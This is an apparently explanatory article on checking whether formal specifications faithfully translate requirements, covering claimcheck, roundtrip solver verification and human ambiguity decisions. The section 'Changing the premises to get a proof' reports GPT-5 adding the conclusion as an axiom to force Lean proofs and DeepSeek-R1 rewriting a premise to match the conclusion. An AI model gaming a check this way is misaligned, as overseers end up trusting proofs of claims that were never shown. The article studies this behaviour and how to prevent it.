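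### Describing a formula without seeing the requirement

Claimcheck, a tool by Amster and colleagues, uses two models to check whether a formula matches the requirement it was translated from. The first model is given only the formula and describes it in plain English. The second compares that description with the requirement, without access to the formula. Amster and colleagues argue that giving one model both the requirement and the formula biases it, because after reading "sort a list" it tends to interpret the formula as describing sorting.

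For example, a program may be required to remove the front element of a list, while the formula sets the output equal to the input from position 0 up to, but not including, the last position. The formula looks plausible, and a program can satisfy it. But the first model describes the result as everything except the last element, so the second model only has to detect that "front" and "last" are different.

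To test the tool, Amster and colleagues compiled 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a formula, of which 1,854 were faithful and 1,380 were not. The formulas are short program specifications in the language Dafny and mathematical statements in Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. Researchers usually make unfaithful pairs by altering correct ones, for example by changing a number or negating a statement, so a judge can score well by recognising formulas that look edited. To penalise judges that reject everything unusual, the team included 1,029 *controls*, which are formulas the team rewrote without changing the meaning, for example by adding "and true" or a double negation.

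The score is the average of two shares, the faithful pairs accepted and the unfaithful pairs rejected, so a judge that always answers "yes" gets 50%. There are two baselines. In both, a single model sees the requirement and the formula together. In one of them, it also gets the list of harmless rewrites and common mismatches that claimcheck's judge receives. All scores in the table are percentages, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge:

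| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| Single model with the list | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck, but the judge also sees the formula | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

The fairer baseline is the single model with the same list, and claimcheck scores 4.2 to 6.0 points higher. When the describing model could see the requirement, the tool's rejection rate for unfaithful pairs fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points. This supports the argument that a model's description is biased towards what it expects to find.

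Claimcheck's higher average comes mostly from accepting more faithful formulas. On Lean, it rejected 88.4% of unfaithful formulas, compared with 95.9% for the baseline, a single model with the list. It missed roughly 77 of the 665 unfaithful Lean formulas, while the baseline missed about 27. A hospital that mainly wants to avoid relying on a wrong safety claim might prefer the single model for Lean. On Dafny, claimcheck was also slightly better at rejecting unfaithful formulas.

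The gain also depends on the judge. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, claimcheck scored up to 27.5 points higher than the plain single model. With the strongest judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, the single model with the list already scored between 92.2% and 95.6%, and claimcheck scored within a point of that on every language. These comparisons used the version in which the judge also sees the formula, which did worse than the standard version in the main test, so the standard version might still help a strong judge.

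The benchmark's errors may also be easier to find than real ones. In Isabelle, 92% of the unfaithful formulas simply state the opposite of the original, as do 83% in Rocq. *Mathesis* (2025) used Lean statements that models had written and people had labelled. On these, direct comparison did better than translating back into English, scoring 0.85 against 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Translating there and back

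Another check uses a solver in place of the judging model. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) applies it to 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law. A language model translates a rule into a formula, translates the formula back into English without seeing the original rule, and then translates that English into a second formula. The solver searches for a situation in which one formula is true and the other false, and if none exists, the two are equivalent.

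The solver can only compare formulas that use the same vocabulary, so the researchers first listed the permitted terms, such as a vehicle's speed at a given time, for each area of law. When the two formulas differed, a model identified the faulty step, corrected it and repeated the later steps, up to three times. The formulas agreed for 45% to 67% of the rules at first and for 79% to 86% after repair, depending on the model and the area of law. Agreement for GPT-5.2's translations reached 91% and 95% when Claude Opus 4.6 diagnosed the errors.

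Agreement between the two formulas is evidence that the translation is faithful, because a random mistake is unlikely to occur twice in the same way. But it isn't proof, because a mistake in the first formula can carry over to the second. Suppose the guideline is "at most 3 ml per dose, for patients of at least 60 kg", and the first formula omits the weight condition. The English version then correctly describes that formula as "at most 3 ml per dose", so the second formula omits the weight condition too. The solver reports that the formulas are equivalent, although both allow 3 ml for a 20 kg child. Comparing the English version with the original guideline, as claimcheck does, could reveal the missing condition.

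Amrollahi and colleagues made such a comparison by using a small language model to flag English versions that contradicted the original rule or were unrelated to it. After repair, it flagged 15% of the rules that had passed the solver's check and 31% of those that had failed. It had also flagged 15% of passing rules before any repair, so the repairs don't seem to have achieved agreement by distorting the rules' meaning. These percentages are rough because the small model is unreliable on legal text.

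One of the researchers also read 25 of the first formulas without knowing the solver's verdict. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful, compared with 8 of the 11 that had failed. Even if the check were worthless, a split at least this favourable would occur by chance about one time in five. Most of the failures in this sample were false alarms about the first formula, perhaps because a later translation step had introduced an error.

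For 26 rules, no repair method produced agreement. Many of these rules contained exceptions, nested combinations of "and" and "or", or limits that depended on another quantity. Safety guidelines often have this form. For example, the limit of 0.05 ml per kilogram depends on the patient's weight.

### Changing the premises to get a proof

If one model writes both the formula and the proof, it can make the proof easier by changing the formula. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 for this on 303 logic problems. In each problem, the model has to determine whether a conclusion follows from some premises. It writes the premises in Lean as *axioms*, which Lean accepts without proof, and then tries to prove the conclusion from them. A model could cheat by adding the conclusion as an axiom.

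The researchers found no sign of systematic cheating when a model did everything in one pass. They told the models which answer to prove and, in some runs, hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. The models usually reported failure instead of forcing a proof. A judging model examined 124 proofs of wrong answers and found an unfaithful translation in only 29. Unfaithful translations accounted for 35% of the errors in runs with the hint and 16% in runs without it, but the numbers are small.

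Splitting the task into two stages produced more unfaithful proofs. The model first wrote the axioms and then had to prove the conclusion without changing them. GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 attempts, and in more than half of these the new axiom was the conclusion itself. A program can detect this by comparing the axioms from the two stages. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed its axioms, but it sometimes mistranslated the premises in the first stage, which this comparison can't detect because there is no earlier version to compare them with.

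One problem has the premise that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo and the conclusion that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. The proof needs a further statement linking the city to the event. DeepSeek-R1 instead wrote the premise as if it were about the event, which made it identical to the conclusion. DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its reasoning that this reading would make the theorem trivial, but the judging model did not detect the change. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly and later added the conclusion as an axiom, but still gave "uncertain" as its final answer.

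Kim and colleagues define gaming as an error that allows a proof which a faithful translation would not, so a model can game a formalisation without intending to deceive anyone. A developer can prevent the kind of change GPT-5 made by having ordinary software insert the approved axioms, so that the model writes only the proof, but someone still has to approve those axioms.

### What people still have to decide

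A formula has one exact meaning, but the sentence it translates may have several. Andresel and colleagues give the example "every request is followed by a grant", where the grant could come in the same step as the request, in the next step or at any later time. No checker can choose between the formulas for these readings, since each formula faithfully translates one of them.

For the pump, a guideline might read, "When the alarm and the call button are not working, stop the pump." This could mean that the pump stops only if both are broken, or if either is. Only under the second reading does the pump stop for a patient whose alarm has failed but whose call button still works. When Andresel and colleagues tested a sentence with this structure, their tool's translation depended on whether its library of solved examples contained a similar sentence. Editing that example changed the translation,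 so whoever maintains the library may be deciding how the tool translates other people's requirements.

A solver can find a situation in which the two readings differ, as it can with two people's formulas for a safe dose. A nurse then only has to answer a question such as "If the alarm is broken and the call button works, should the pump stop?" A tool called ARTEMIS uses this approach for temporal logic.

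A language model can generate a candidate threshold, such as the 50-record limit in the Cedar code, but a privacy officer has to weigh the legitimate searches that limit would block against the unnecessary records it would let through.

Exceptions are easy to overlook because a formula without them is shorter and often easier to prove. The people who wrote the policy need to see each exception that the translation dropped or widened, along with a case it affects. For the ban on duplicate entries, one such case is a nurse who measures a patient's blood pressure twice and gets the same reading. The code would block the second entry even if the nurse confirmed that it was a new measurement.
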